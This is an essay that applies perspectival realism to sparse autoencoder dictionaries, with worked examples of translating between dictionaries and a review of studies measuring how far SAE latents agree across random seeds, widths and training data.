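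### Judging a claim from another perspective

In 2018 Massimi gave a general account of how scientists can do this. She adapted the philosopher John MacFarlane's distinction between the context of use, in which someone makes a claim, and the context of assessment, in which someone judges it. The truth of "I am hungry" depends on who says it, but not on who judges it. If relativists about taste are right, the truth of "liquorice is delicious" depends on the tastes of whoever judges it.

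According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimi thinks that every scientific perspective is both a context of use, which sets standards for its own claims, and a context of assessment, from which scientists evaluate claims made in other perspectives. These standards, which she calls "standards of performance-adequacy", can include agreement with observation, consistency and fruitfulness. Perspectives apply them differently. A measurement that was precise enough for Newton might be far too rough for a particle physicist today, but both want precision. The standards have to be shared, because otherwise a claim could be justified just by the standards of the perspective it came from, but meeting even shared standards doesn't make a claim true.

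One of her examples, which Chirimuuta discusses in a chapter of *Understanding Perspectivism* (edited by Massimi and McCoy, 2020), is the claim that water is a liquid with viscosity. The claim is true in hydrodynamics and false in statistical mechanics, which treats water as many molecules. But physicists can derive viscosity within statistical mechanics, so the claim survives assessment from outside the perspective in which they first made it.

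The philosopher Hasok Chang argues that perspectives are typically incommensurable, and that scientists have no method independent of all perspectives for choosing between them. His claim is less plausible for dictionaries than for whole conceptual frameworks, because two dictionaries for one layer are lists of directions in the same space, and a researcher can compare them number by number.

Assessment from outside can be valuable even when it doesn't end in agreement. Holland, de Regt and Drukarch (2024), in *Two scientific perspectives on nerve signal propagation*, describe a dispute over how signals travel along nerves. The standard model, which Hodgkin and Huxley published in 1952, treats the nerve's membrane as an electric circuit and assumes that its capacitance, or ability to store charge, is constant. This is reasonable for their experiments, in which they held the voltage steady,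 but biophysicists who study nerve signals through thermodynamics object that it isn't reasonable for a moving signal. These biophysicists also point out that a nerve releases heat and reabsorbs much of it as the signal passes, which the standard model can't explain. Holland and colleagues think the value of having both perspectives has less to do with which is true than with progress in understanding. Scientists who criticise the simplifying assumptions behind a rival model find questions that its users have overlooked.

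Ruyant, in *Perspectival Realism and Norms of Scientific Representation*, doubts that mutual assessment is enough for realism. If scientists can test a claim from two perspectives, the perspectives must share some standards, which Ruyant calls a "super-context". A claim that passes is less local than before, which is a kind of progress. But the super-context is only a broader perspective, so if truth was relative to begin with, it still is. Ruyant also considers Massimi's view that perspectives affect only how scientists justify their claims. He is not convinced that this is an alternative to ordinary realism, partly because a justified claim can be false.

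For dictionaries, the super-context consists of the network's weights, its activations and the experiments people can run on it. These are the same for users of every width, so Ruyant's criticism doesn't make features relative to width. But it does suggest that the reply is moving toward ordinary realism, because people who judge two dictionaries by how the network behaves are using a standard that comes from neither dictionary, as an ordinary realist would recommend.

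### A translation test

Massimi's requirement that a claim be assessable from other perspectives can be made more exact for dictionaries. Suppose that researchers want to check claims made with dictionary A by using dictionary B. They need a translation, a rule that turns the activities of A's latents into activities for B's. It should meet four conditions:

1. The rule is fixed. Researchers settle it on one set of texts and test it on another.
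2. The rule is sparse. Each latent in A corresponds to only a few latents in B.
3. The translated activities rebuild nearly the same activation through B's decoder as the original activities do through A's. They should also be close to the activities that B's own encoder computes.
4. Changing some of A's latents has nearly the same effect on the network's output as making the translated change to B's.

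Let $\mathbf{f}_A$ be the activities of A's latents, $\mathbf{f}_A'$ the activities after someone has changed them, $T$ the translation, and $F$ the part of the network that comes after the layer. Leaving out the decoders' offsets, the main requirements of the last two conditions are

$$W_B^{\mathrm{dec}}\,T(\mathbf{f}_A) \approx W_A^{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}_A$$

$$F\big(\mathbf{x} + W_B^{\mathrm{dec}}[\,T(\mathbf{f}_A') - T(\mathbf{f}_A)\,]\big) \approx F\big(\mathbf{x} + W_A^{\mathrm{dec}}[\,\mathbf{f}_A' - \mathbf{f}_A\,]\big)$$

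If the first equation held exactly for both the original and the changed activities, the second would follow, since the later layers would receive the same vector either way. The second is still worth testing because a small difference between two vectors can have a large effect on the output, and because an experimenter can set the latents to combinations that never occur in ordinary text.

In the base64 example, a translation could add up the activities of the three latents at width 4,096 to get the activity of the single latent at width 512. If the translation passed, the claim that the network represents base64 here would survive, along with any prediction about the effect of removing base64 altogether. The claim that base64 has no parts would not survive, because nothing in the wide dictionary corresponds to that claim.

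The stitching and meta-SAEs of Leask and colleagues already do part of this. A meta-SAE in effect translates each of a dictionary's directions into a sparse combination of about four counterparts. Theirs lost nearly half of the variance, though a larger one might lose less.

### Three colours and three shapes

Smith's coloured shapes show how two dictionaries can pass this test on some inputs and fail it on others.

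Suppose a layer represents red, green and blue by the directions $\mathbf{c}_1, \mathbf{c}_2, \mathbf{c}_3$, and circle, square and triangle by $\mathbf{s}_1, \mathbf{s}_2, \mathbf{s}_3$. All six directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The narrow dictionary has one latent for each colour, with activity $p_i$, and one for each shape, with activity $q_j$. The wide dictionary has nine latents, one for each combination. Their directions are the sums $\mathbf{c}_i + \mathbf{s}_j$, and their activities are $z_{ij}$. The two reconstructions are

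$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_6 = \sum_i p_i\,\mathbf{c}_i + \sum_j q_j\,\mathbf{s}_j, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}_9 = \sum_{i,j} z_{ij}\,(\mathbf{c}_i + \mathbf{s}_j)$$

To translate from nine latents to six, add up the combinations that contain each colour and each shape:

$$p_i = \sum_j z_{ij}, \qquad q_j = \sum_i z_{ij}$$

Substituting these into $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_6$ gives $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_9$, whatever the activities are. The rule is also sparse, because each of the nine latents contributes to only two of the six. To translate in the other direction, give each combination the smaller of its two activities:

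$$z_{ij} = \min(p_i,\, q_j)$$

When the network is shown a blue square, with colour and shape both at strength $a$, the activation is $a(\mathbf{c}_3 + \mathbf{s}_2)$. In the narrow dictionary, the blue latent and the square latent are each active at $a$. The translation gives $z_{32} = \min(a, a) = a$ and sets every other combination to zero, because its colour, its shape or both are absent. Both dictionaries therefore reconstruct the activation perfectly, the narrow one with two active latents and the other with one. The same holds for every other combination of one colour and one shape at equal strength.

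The dictionaries also agree about some interventions. To turn the blue square into a red one, a user of the narrow dictionary moves the activity $a$ from the latent for blue to the latent for red. A user of the wide dictionary switches off the latent for blue squares and switches on the one for red squares. Each adds $a(\mathbf{c}_1 - \mathbf{c}_3)$ to the activation, so the later layers receive the same vector and produce the same output. No measurement can distinguish the two accounts as long as every activation represents one colour and one shape at equal strength.

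The accounts differ elsewhere because the nine directions don't fill the six-dimensional space. Consider the vector

$$\mathbf{n} = \mathbf{c}_1 + \mathbf{c}_2 + \mathbf{c}_3 - \mathbf{s}_1 - \mathbf{s}_2 - \mathbf{s}_3$$

Its dot product with any $\mathbf{c}_i + \mathbf{s}_j$ is $1 - 1 = 0$, so it is perpendicular to all nine directions, and they span at most five dimensions. They span exactly five, because $\mathbf{c}_1+\mathbf{s}_1$, $\mathbf{c}_1+\mathbf{s}_2$, $\mathbf{c}_1+\mathbf{s}_3$, $\mathbf{c}_2+\mathbf{s}_1$ and $\mathbf{c}_3+\mathbf{s}_1$ are independent. Each of the last four contains a colour or shape that none of the other four has, so if a combination of the five equals zero, the coefficients of those four must be zero, and then the first coefficient must be zero too. In any sum of the nine directions, the total amount of colour equals the total amount of shape.

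The wide dictionary therefore can't represent a colour without a shape. If the activation is $a\,\mathbf{c}_3$, for blue alone, the narrow dictionary reconstructs it perfectly with one latent. The translation into the wide dictionary gives nine zeros, because every shape has an activity of zero. The wide dictionary can do better than that with other activities, but never perfectly:

| Latents used in the wide dictionary | Reconstruction of blue alone | Share of squared length lost |
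|---|---|---|
| One, such as blue square at $a/2$ | $\tfrac{a}{2}(\mathbf{c}_3 + \mathbf{s}_2)$ | 1/2 |
| All three blue combinations at $a/4$ | $\tfrac{3a}{4}\mathbf{c}_3 + \tfrac{a}{4}(\mathbf{s}_1 + \mathbf{s}_2 + \mathbf{s}_3)$ | 1/4 |
| All nine, with negative activities allowed | $a\,\mathbf{c}_3 - \tfrac{a}{6}\mathbf{n}$ | 1/6 |

SAEs normally don't allow negative activities, so 1/4 is the practical limit. Adding a fixed offset wouldn't solve the problem, since colours alone, shapes alone and combinations would each need a different offset. The dictionary also works poorly when colour and shape are both present at unequal strengths.

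We can now test what looked like a difference of viewpoint. Researchers can find text that mentions a colour but no shape, and check whether the wide dictionary's reconstruction gets worse. They can also take the activation for a blue square and remove the blue. With the narrow dictionary, they do this by setting one latent to zero, which leaves $a\,\mathbf{s}_2$, a square of no colour, but the wide dictionary has no equivalent operation.

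How the later layers respond matters too. If they treat $a\,\mathbf{s}_2$ as a square, the network can use shape without colour, and the narrow dictionary describes it better. But suppose $a = 1$ and the later neurons respond only when the sum of a colour's strength and a shape's strength exceeds 1.5. A blue square reaches 2, while blue or square alone reaches only 1 and has no effect. Blue then has an effect only in combination with a shape, which supports the wide dictionary's account even though that dictionary reconstructs blue alone badly. However, if the network has never processed a colourless square, an odd response might only show that the activation is unfamiliar.

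Two objects at once cause a different problem. If their activations add up, a blue square with a red circle gives the same activation as a blue circle with a red square. The narrow dictionary has four active latents, which don't indicate which colour belongs to which shape. The translation makes all four combinations active at full strength, and translating back gives twice the original activation. The wide dictionary could instead reconstruct the activation from either pair of objects alone. A researcher who then reported a blue square and a red circle would be claiming more than the activation shows, since it is the same for both pairs.

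### Dictionaries trained to agree

A researcher can avoid the need for translation by training several dictionaries together. Bart Bussmann and colleagues took this approach in 2025 with Matryoshka SAEs, named after nested Russian dolls. In outline, the loss adds up the errors that the first $m$ latents make by themselves, for every width $m$ on a list $M$ that the researcher chooses, and then adds the usual sparsity penalty:

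$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m \in M} \Big\lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, W_i^{\mathrm{dec}} \Big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f})$$

Each narrow dictionary is the first part of the next wider one, so every latent in it has an exact counterpart at the greater width. A general latent can't disappear as the dictionary widens, because the narrow part would then lose the information. This nesting directly addresses the cause of feature splitting, and it had some success on absorption in *SAEBench*.

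Such agreement is weak evidence about the network because the training forces it, just as matching statements from two witnesses are weak evidence if the witnesses prepared them together. On Wang and colleagues' artificial data, the nested dictionaries were barely closer to the known directions than a standard SAE's dictionary was.

The latents an SAE learns also still depend on the researcher's choices. Suppose someone trains a Matryoshka SAE on the coloured shapes with widths of six and nine. The first six latents have to reconstruct the activations well on their own. Six combination latents would leave three of the nine cases uncovered, so separate latents for colours and shapes have a lower loss unless the penalty on activity is heavy. If the smallest width is nine, the combinations can reconstruct everything with less activity, so they have the lower loss again. Within each SAE, the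 nested widths don't conflict, but the two SAEs give different accounts of how the network stores colour.

### One simulated agent, two descriptions

In an example from outside interpretability, Randall Beer and Paul Williams (2015) explained the behaviour of a very simple simulated agent in two ways, using information theory and dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how a system's state changes over time. Chirimuuta reports that some phenomena appear in both descriptions. After successfully translating between the two, Beer and Williams concluded that the theories are like lenses, and that neither by itself makes any claim about "what's really going on".

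Chirimuuta compares this with a dispute about the motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls movement. Some neuroscientists think that its neurons code for movements. For example, they have found neurons that fire most when an arm moves in one direction and less the further the movement is from that direction. Others think that the motor cortex is a pattern generator. They record many neurons at once and reduce the data, perhaps from a hundred dimensions to about ten, to follow the state of the whole population. Each group has claimed that it can derive the other's main findings. On Massimi's account, this ought to support both perspectives, but each group took it as a reason to do without the other's.

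Chirimuuta turns this into a dilemma for Massimi. If the claims that scientists assess across perspectives are only the models' quantitative predictions, the two perspectives do endorse each other, but a view restricted to such predictions is instrumentalism. If the claims also concern what the motor cortex is, the perspectives no longer endorse each other. One is then truer than the other, and Massimi must abandon pluralism. Chirimuuta adopts a more modest notion on which a claim can be true in one perspective and false in another. A perspectival realist about features can't adopt this notion without giving up Independence.

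The dilemma carries over to dictionaries wherever a translation works. For single coloured shapes, users of the two dictionaries agree about every activation and every matched intervention but disagree about how the network stores colour. But their accounts lead to different, testable predictions about inputs with a colour and no shape, which makes the first half of the dilemma less serious. The second half remains, because the experiment will probably show that one account is better. A perspectival realist can accept this result, since Plurality doesn't require every dictionary to be right about everything, but the case then doesn't support Plurality.

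### Translations that are too easy

A flexible enough translation can make almost any two dictionaries consistent. A researcher could use A's decoder to rebuild the activation and then feed the result into B's encoder. This is a fixed rule, and it will generally preserve the reconstruction if both dictionaries reconstruct accurately. But it would work equally well for a dictionary of animals and a dictionary of the fifty numbers behind them, so it shows only that both dictionaries are accurate.

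Requiring translations to be sparse rules this out only if the limit is strict. The activations of GPT-2 Small have 768 entries. If a dictionary's directions span that space, any vector in it is a sum of at most 768 of them, with positive or negative weights. Allowing several hundred counterparts for each latent would therefore rule out very little, but allowing only four, as in the meta-SAE, is a real restriction.

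Even a strict limit doesn't exclude every bad dictionary. A dictionary could memorise 9,000 slightly different pictures of coloured shapes, 1,000 for each combination of colour and shape, with one latent for each picture. Every latent would translate quite well into one colour and one shape, so the translation would be very sparse. Testing the dictionary on new pictures would reveal the problem, because none of the memorised latents would be active. Translating in the other direction would also reveal it, because the latent for blue would correspond to 3,000 latents instead of a few.

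Researchers should therefore test translations in both directions and on new inputs. To judge whether a score is good, they also need a baseline, such as how well the same kind of translation works between a real dictionary and one with random directions. A failure in one direction doesn't always mean a dictionary is bad, though. A general latent that splits into fifty specific ones would fail a strict limit on the number of latents in a translation, even if all fifty were accurate.

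Accurate translation between dictionaries also doesn't rule out a shared mistake. Suppose one SAE trained on the drawing network has a latent for giraffes, and a wider one has separate latents for fat giraffes and thin giraffes. The sum of the two specific latents might closely match the giraffe latent, and removing giraffes might have the same effect with either dictionary. Both dictionaries would still miss the fifty numbers that the network computes with.

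The motor cortex may be a real case of this. Experimenters often restrain a monkey and have it repeat a simple reaching task. Chirimuuta suggests that the stable links between single neurons and movements may depend partly on these conditions. Surya Ganguli and colleagues have argued that the simple patterns found in whole populations reflect the simplicity of the tasks. If both claims are right, the single-neuron and population accounts agree partly because they rest on the same simplified experiments. SAEs of different widths usually learn from the same text, and they share assumptions about what features are, so they are open to the same kind of mistake.

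### When two accounts become one

If two dictionaries translate perfectly into each other, so that every claim about reconstruction and intervention carries over, the perspectival realist has a different problem. The dictionaries then give one account of the network in two notations, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit give the same temperature on two scales. Ruyant similarly argues that snow isn't a matter of perspective in any interesting sense just because English speakers say "snow" and Spanish speakers say "nieve".

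A translation may also be complete in only one direction. In the six-dimensional example, the six latents can reconstruct anything the nine can, but the nine cannot reconstruct everything the six can. Ruyant discusses a comparable pair of models from Morrison. Euler's model treats water as having no viscosity and suits large bodies of water away from solid boundaries. Prandtl's includes viscosity and suits water near a boundary, where friction matters. Ruyant observes that where each model applies depends on the water and not on who is using the model, so perspectivism has no advantage here over a realism that allows for partial models. Similarly, the nine-latent dictionary works where colour and shape occur together at equal strength, and whether they do is a fact about the activation.

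Perspectival realism is most plausible when each dictionary has latents the other lacks, but the two agree wherever they overlap. For example, one may have a latent for "make sure" but none for some rare chemical element, while the other has the reverse. The philosopher Sandra Mitchell holds that scientists gain knowledge by integrating incomplete models. Chirimuuta adds that, on this view, the models remain distinct after integration.

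Dictionaries seem easier to merge than most scientific models, at least in principle. A researcher can combine every well-supported latent from two dictionaries into one longer list. She can include both "dog" and "labrador", even though an SAE trained with a penalty on activity tends to split or absorb the general latent. Perhaps no single SAE trained this way will ever give a complete list, but that is a limit of the instrument. Once the researcher has combined the lists and tested them against the network, her knowledge no longer depends on the width of any one dictionary.

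## How much dictionaries agree: the measurements

Since 2025, several groups have measured how many latents two dictionaries trained on the same network share, which a researcher would want to know before merging the dictionaries into one longer list. Their figures range from about 2% to more than 90%, partly because the groups trained different SAEs and partly because they used different rules for deciding that two latents are the same.

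### When two latents count as the same

The latents in a dictionary have no natural order, so latent 57 in one dictionary need not correspond to latent 57 in another. Researchers therefore pair latents by the cosine similarity of their directions. The simplest rule pairs each latent with the most similar latent in the other dictionary, so several latents can share a partner. A stricter rule puts each latent in only one pair. Researchers usually apply it with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the set of pairs with the highest average similarity.

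They then report either that average or the share of pairs above a threshold, usually 0.7. The two numbers can differ widely. If half of the pairs are identical and half are perpendicular, the average is 0.5 and the share is 50%. If every pair has a similarity of 0.5, the average is still 0.5 but the share is zero. A similarity of 0.7 means an angle of about 46 degrees, which is much closer than chance would produce, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

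### Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which an SAE starts training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. Most were TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ most active latents on each input and set the rest to zero.

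Paulo and Belrose used a strict matching rule. Each latent has a direction in the decoder and another in the encoder that helps determine when the latent is active. They ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

By this rule, two dictionaries of width 32,768 for a layer of the language model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents. Dictionaries of width about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Most latents either had a close partner or had nothing similar in the other dictionary, so the results don't depend much on the exact threshold.

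The share of a dictionary's latents that have no partner in any other dictionary falls slowly as researchers train more dictionaries. With nine seeds on Pythia, it was still about 35%. The curve that best fitted the decline levels off above zero, which suggests that some latents would remain unique however many dictionaries researchers trained.

Many of the unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of about 0.1 and an unrelated description. Latents that recur in more dictionaries have better descriptions on average, but a latent with a good description may not recur.

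Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement fell when they made the dictionaries wider or let more latents be active, and rose when they trained for longer. Standard SAEs, which penalize activity instead of setting a fixed limit on it, agreed more than TopK SAEs even at equal sparsity. These results help explain why Leask and colleagues found matches for 94% of latents in dictionaries of equal width, since they used standard SAEs that were mostly narrower than Paulo and Belrose's.

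Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs diverge as they get larger, and that people should treat a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of the features a network really uses. However, the number of shared latents can grow even as the shared percentage falls. If two dictionaries of width 1,000 share 60% of their latents, they have 600 in common, while two of width 4,000 that share 40% have 1,600 in common.

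### Attempts to make dictionaries more stable

The problem also occurs in vision models. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the vision model DINOv2, changing only the seed. After one-to-one matching, the average similarity was about 0.5. As a first approximation, they interpret this as half of the concepts recurring and half being new, though that doesn't follow from an average. The results were similar when they changed 5% or 10% of the data.

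Their remedy, the archetypal SAE, requires every latent's direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. A relaxed version allows small departures. Fel and colleagues report that the method makes image dictionaries about as stable as those from older techniques, while still reconstructing accurately. But it may not carry over to text, because another group that tried it on a language model couldn't get competitive reconstructions.

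Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They trained several SAE designs on Pythia 160M, each with 16,384 latents, and found an average similarity of 0.80 between TopK dictionaries with different seeds. This is compatible with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found for the same model, because it is an average rather than a share and comes from narrower dictionaries at a different place in the network. Song and colleagues also tried several settings for each design and kept those that agreed best, so 0.80 shows what tuning can achieve and may not be typical.

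In their results, frequently active latents matched more closely than rare ones. The average similarity was 0.96 for the most frequently active latents and 0.51 for the rarest. A language model also rated how alike the descriptions of paired latents were, on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a similarity above 0.58 scored 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 scored 1.7. About 83% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58.

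Artificial data, where the true directions are known, show that low agreement between dictionaries can understate their accuracy. In one test, Song and colleagues used 80 true directions and SAEs with 160 latents. The true directions had an average similarity of 0.95 to their best matches in a dictionary, but two trained dictionaries had an average similarity of only 0.77 to each other. When an SAE has more latents than there are true directions, it can have several good matches for one direction, and different runs produce different sets of matches. However, the 0.95 score does not cover the 80 latents left over, and on a real network nobody could tell which latents those were.

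Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more stable than standard ones, whereas Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. One reason may be that Song and colleagues' standard SAEs had many rarely active latents, which matched badly and lowered the average.

More training data also increases agreement. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) used Paulo and Belrose's matching rule to compare SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with references trained on 500 million. As training data increased, the share of latents in common with the reference rose from 2% to 17% to 29% for a variant of the TopK design on Gemma 2 2B, and from 28% to 41% to 47% for standard SAEs. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million activations, so a dictionary's reconstructions can be good long before its latents settle.

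In the same experiment, measured agreement depended heavily on the matching rule. At 5 million activations, the encoder and decoder matchings chose the same partner for 67% of the TopK variant's latents, but only 2% also passed the 0.7 threshold. A latent's best available partner can be dissimilar to it. In a standard SAE, one latent for words about cancer, diseases and medical research was matched with a latent for mathematical expressions and code.

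These figures may still overstate how much independent runs agree. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the two features have the same position in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights, so they probably started from the same ones.

### A theory on which the disagreement is expected

In October 2026, Peng and colleagues proposed that networks could have a fixed set of features even though trained dictionaries differ. Their theory starts from a postulate about the vector $f(x)$ that a model computes for an input $x$:

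$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

The matrix $A$ has $M$ columns of length 1, which are the directions of the atomic features, or atoms. The list $z(x)$ gives the strength of each atom on the input. No strength is negative, and at most $K$ of them are above zero. The postulate also requires that the strengths can be recovered from the vector, which Peng and colleagues express as a condition on $A$. For some $\gamma > 0$,

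$$\lVert A v \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ non-zero entries}$$

This is enough because if two lists of strengths gave the same vector, their difference would have at most $2K$ non-zero entries, and $A$ would turn it into zero. Under the condition, that happens only if the difference is itself zero, so the two lists are the same.

The first theorem is about rivals to the atoms. Suppose that another dictionary, with $m$ directions and at most $k$ active on any input, also meets the condition on recovery and reproduces $f(x)$ exactly for every input. If the inputs are varied enough, then the rival has to be the same as the atomic dictionary, apart from the order of the list, whenever

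- it has the same size and the same limit on active directions ($m = M$ and $k = K$),
- it has a lower limit ($k < K$), or
- it is smaller and its limit is less than twice as high ($m < M$ and $k < 2K$).

Therefore, no rival dictionary can give shorter descriptions than the atoms do, and a smaller rival must allow for at least twice as many directions on an input. Peng and colleagues compare this to choosing a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree" to save space. But they would need a second word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree alone, and would have been better off with "tree" and "sidewalk".

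Richness is the requirement that inputs be varied enough. Every set of $K$ atoms must occur together on inputs where no other atoms are active, and their strengths must vary freely across those inputs. More precisely, the strengths of the $K$ atoms on each input where no others are active give a point in a $K$-dimensional space, and no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces, such as lines and planes through zero, can contain all of these points.

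The example of three colours and three shapes, in which each input has one colour and one shape at equal strength, has $K = 2$ and fails this condition in two ways. For blue and square, every point lies on the line where the two strengths are equal. For blue and red, there are no points except possibly zero, because no input has both colours. The theorem's conclusion also fails, because the dictionary of nine combinations describes every input exactly with one active latent instead of two.

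Strictly speaking, no model with a limited input length satisfies richness if $K$ is 2 or more, because it has finitely many possible inputs, and a finite set of points always fits on a finite number of lines. So the theorem can't show by itself that a real network has only one efficient dictionary. It can still be useful, since mathematicians often idealise large finite sets as infinite ones.

### What the theory predicts for a dictionary that is too small

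Real SAEs presumably have far fewer latents than a model has atoms, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues' second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the $m$ most common. A dictionary of width $m$ whose loss is within a constant factor of the best possible will recover atom $i$ if

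$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for some constant $C$. Recovering an atom means that some latent has nearly the same direction and is active on nearly the same inputs. As $m$ grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, so progressively rarer atoms meet the condition.

This theorem requires that each input have exactly $K$ active atoms, that the SAE use the same number, that the strengths vary smoothly, and that no atom occur almost only when another does. A third theorem relaxes the last condition for families of one parent feature and two child features. It guarantees that the dictionary has latents active on the right inputs, but not that their directions are right, because an SAE can subtract some of the parent's direction from a child's without changing when either is active.

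The guarantee is also weak. If the frequencies of the atoms follow a power law, $p_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, the theorem guarantees that the number recovered grows at least in proportion to $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. When $\alpha = 2$, this lower bound grows as $\sqrt{m}$, so making a dictionary 32 times as wide guarantees only about 5.7 times as many recovered atoms. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share than the theorem guarantees.

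They proved restricted versions of the theorems themselves, then used AI to prove the final versions, and have published checks of the results in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. These checks can rule out errors in the reasoning but can't establish whether real networks satisfy the postulate.

### Three tests of the atomic theory

The theory predicts that many latents in a narrow dictionary will recur in every wider one, that dictionaries trained on different texts will share latents, and that wide enough dictionaries will have latents for both general and specific features. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 (3,072 numbers per vector) and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B (4,096). They used 90 million texts and nine dictionary widths, doubling from 512 to 131,072. The limit on active latents rose with width, from 32 for the narrowest dictionaries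 to 128 for the two widest.

To compare dictionaries of different widths, they paired latents one to one, making as many pairs as possible with a similarity of at least 0.7. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of latents for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a partner in each of the five wider dictionaries. When they matched latents by how closely their activity correlated, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. More common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

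This is strong evidence against the idea that a wider dictionary replaces everything in a narrower one. But agreement in the other direction has to be low, because a dictionary with 4,096 latents can supply partners for at most 3% of the latents in one with 131,072. The figure of about 70% also combines separate comparisons. A latent can have a similarity of 0.7 to one partner at width 8,192 and to another at width 131,072 even if those two partners are perpendicular, so it may not have survived as a single stable direction.

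To test agreement across training texts, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of width 16,384 on five collections. One contained all 13 of their data sets, one contained only the sets built from Wikipedia, one contained the rest, and two came from dividing the sets at random. Between 26% and 59% of the latents matched across pairs of collections. As a baseline they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. The PCA directions mostly had no matches, and the highest share that matched was 15%.

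The SAEs did much better than PCA, so similarity between the texts can't by itself explain why the SAEs' latents recur. But the range is hard to interpret because some of the collections overlap. PCA is also a fairly easy baseline to beat, since its directions must be perpendicular and can rotate when the data vary almost equally along several of them. A comparison with SAEs trained on a network with random weights would be a harder test.

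To test general and specific features, they used labelled texts about word prefixes, places and species. For each category, they selected the latent that best identified it and scored that latent on new texts. At every level of generality, the average score was highest at one of the two largest widths.

Some general latents disappeared and then returned as the dictionaries got wider, including the one for the prefix "a". At width 512, the Gemini dictionary's latent for it responded to at least 88% of the examples of each of the four more specific prefixes tested ("ab", "ah", "ap" and "as"). At width 2,048, the nearest equivalent still responded to every example of "ah" but only 24% of "ab", 34% of "ap" and 39% of "as". At width 131,072, one latent again responded to at least 93% of each, alongside separate latents for the specific prefixes. This counts against the view that wider dictionaries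 always lose general features. But the dip depended on how many active latents the narrower dictionaries could have, so the sparsity setting may explain the return as much as width does.

### How far the atomic theory reaches

The theory can explain several results from other studies. If SAEs recover common atoms first, dictionaries trained with different seeds should agree on frequent latents and disagree on rare ones, as Song and colleagues observed. Paulo and Belrose found the same tendency, but they also found a significant number of unmatched latents that were active more often than the shared ones. These exceptions are harder to explain with the theory.

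Peng and colleagues propose allowing more active latents to remedy splitting, but Paulo and Belrose found that this reduced agreement between seeds. Both could be right if there is a best intermediate number, since too many active latents give an SAE more ways to reconstruct the same vector. Song and colleagues found such a number, with agreement falling on either side of it. But researchers could attribute many disappointing results to the wrong number of active latents, unless they can determine the right number without looking at agreement.

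The tests also cover only two models, both of which represent whole texts, whereas most disputes about features concern a language model's activations at a particular layer and token. Peng and colleagues name such activations as a natural next step. Finally, the theorems assume that vectors are sums of a few atoms. They explain why dictionaries would agree if that assumption were true, and the tests confirm predictions that follow from it, but a sceptic about features doubts the assumption.

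### Subspaces that recur when latents do not

Some disagreement between dictionaries may come from choosing different directions within the same region of activation space. Suppose that one dictionary has latents along three perpendicular directions, $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another has latents along

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,\,2,\,-1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,\,-1,\,2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,\,2,\,2)$$

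These directions are also perpendicular to each other and have length 1, but each has a similarity of at most 2/3 to any direction in the first dictionary. At a threshold of 0.7, the two dictionaries share no latents, yet their directions span the same three-dimensional space.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in GPT-2. They trained 96 TopK SAEs of width 16,384 that differed only in the seed. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent whose decoder direction had a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. Requiring one-to-one matches gave almost the same results.

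On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other dictionaries. About 52% of latents were stable (recurring in at least 95% of the runs) and 10% were unstable (recurring in at most 5%). More training reduced the unstable share only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Standard SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately but were much more stable, with 76% to 81% of latents stable and fewer than 1% unstable. This supports Paulo and Belrose's ranking of the designs over Song and colleagues'.

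The unstable latents are mostly about spelling. The word "substring" appears in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents, whose descriptions more often mention phrases. A typical unstable latent responds to words beginning with "Tor", and a typical stable one to the phrase "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Removing unstable latents affected reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents because they are active less often. An average over ordinary text could still hide a large effect on the few passages where a rare latent is active.

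To test for shared subspaces, Gerasimov and colleagues took the main directions along which one dictionary's unstable latents vary and measured how well they accounted for the unstable latents of another. The first dictionary's directions did almost as well as the second dictionary's own. This comparison matters because the unstable latents spread over roughly 60% of the dimensions, so two such subspaces would overlap considerably by chance.

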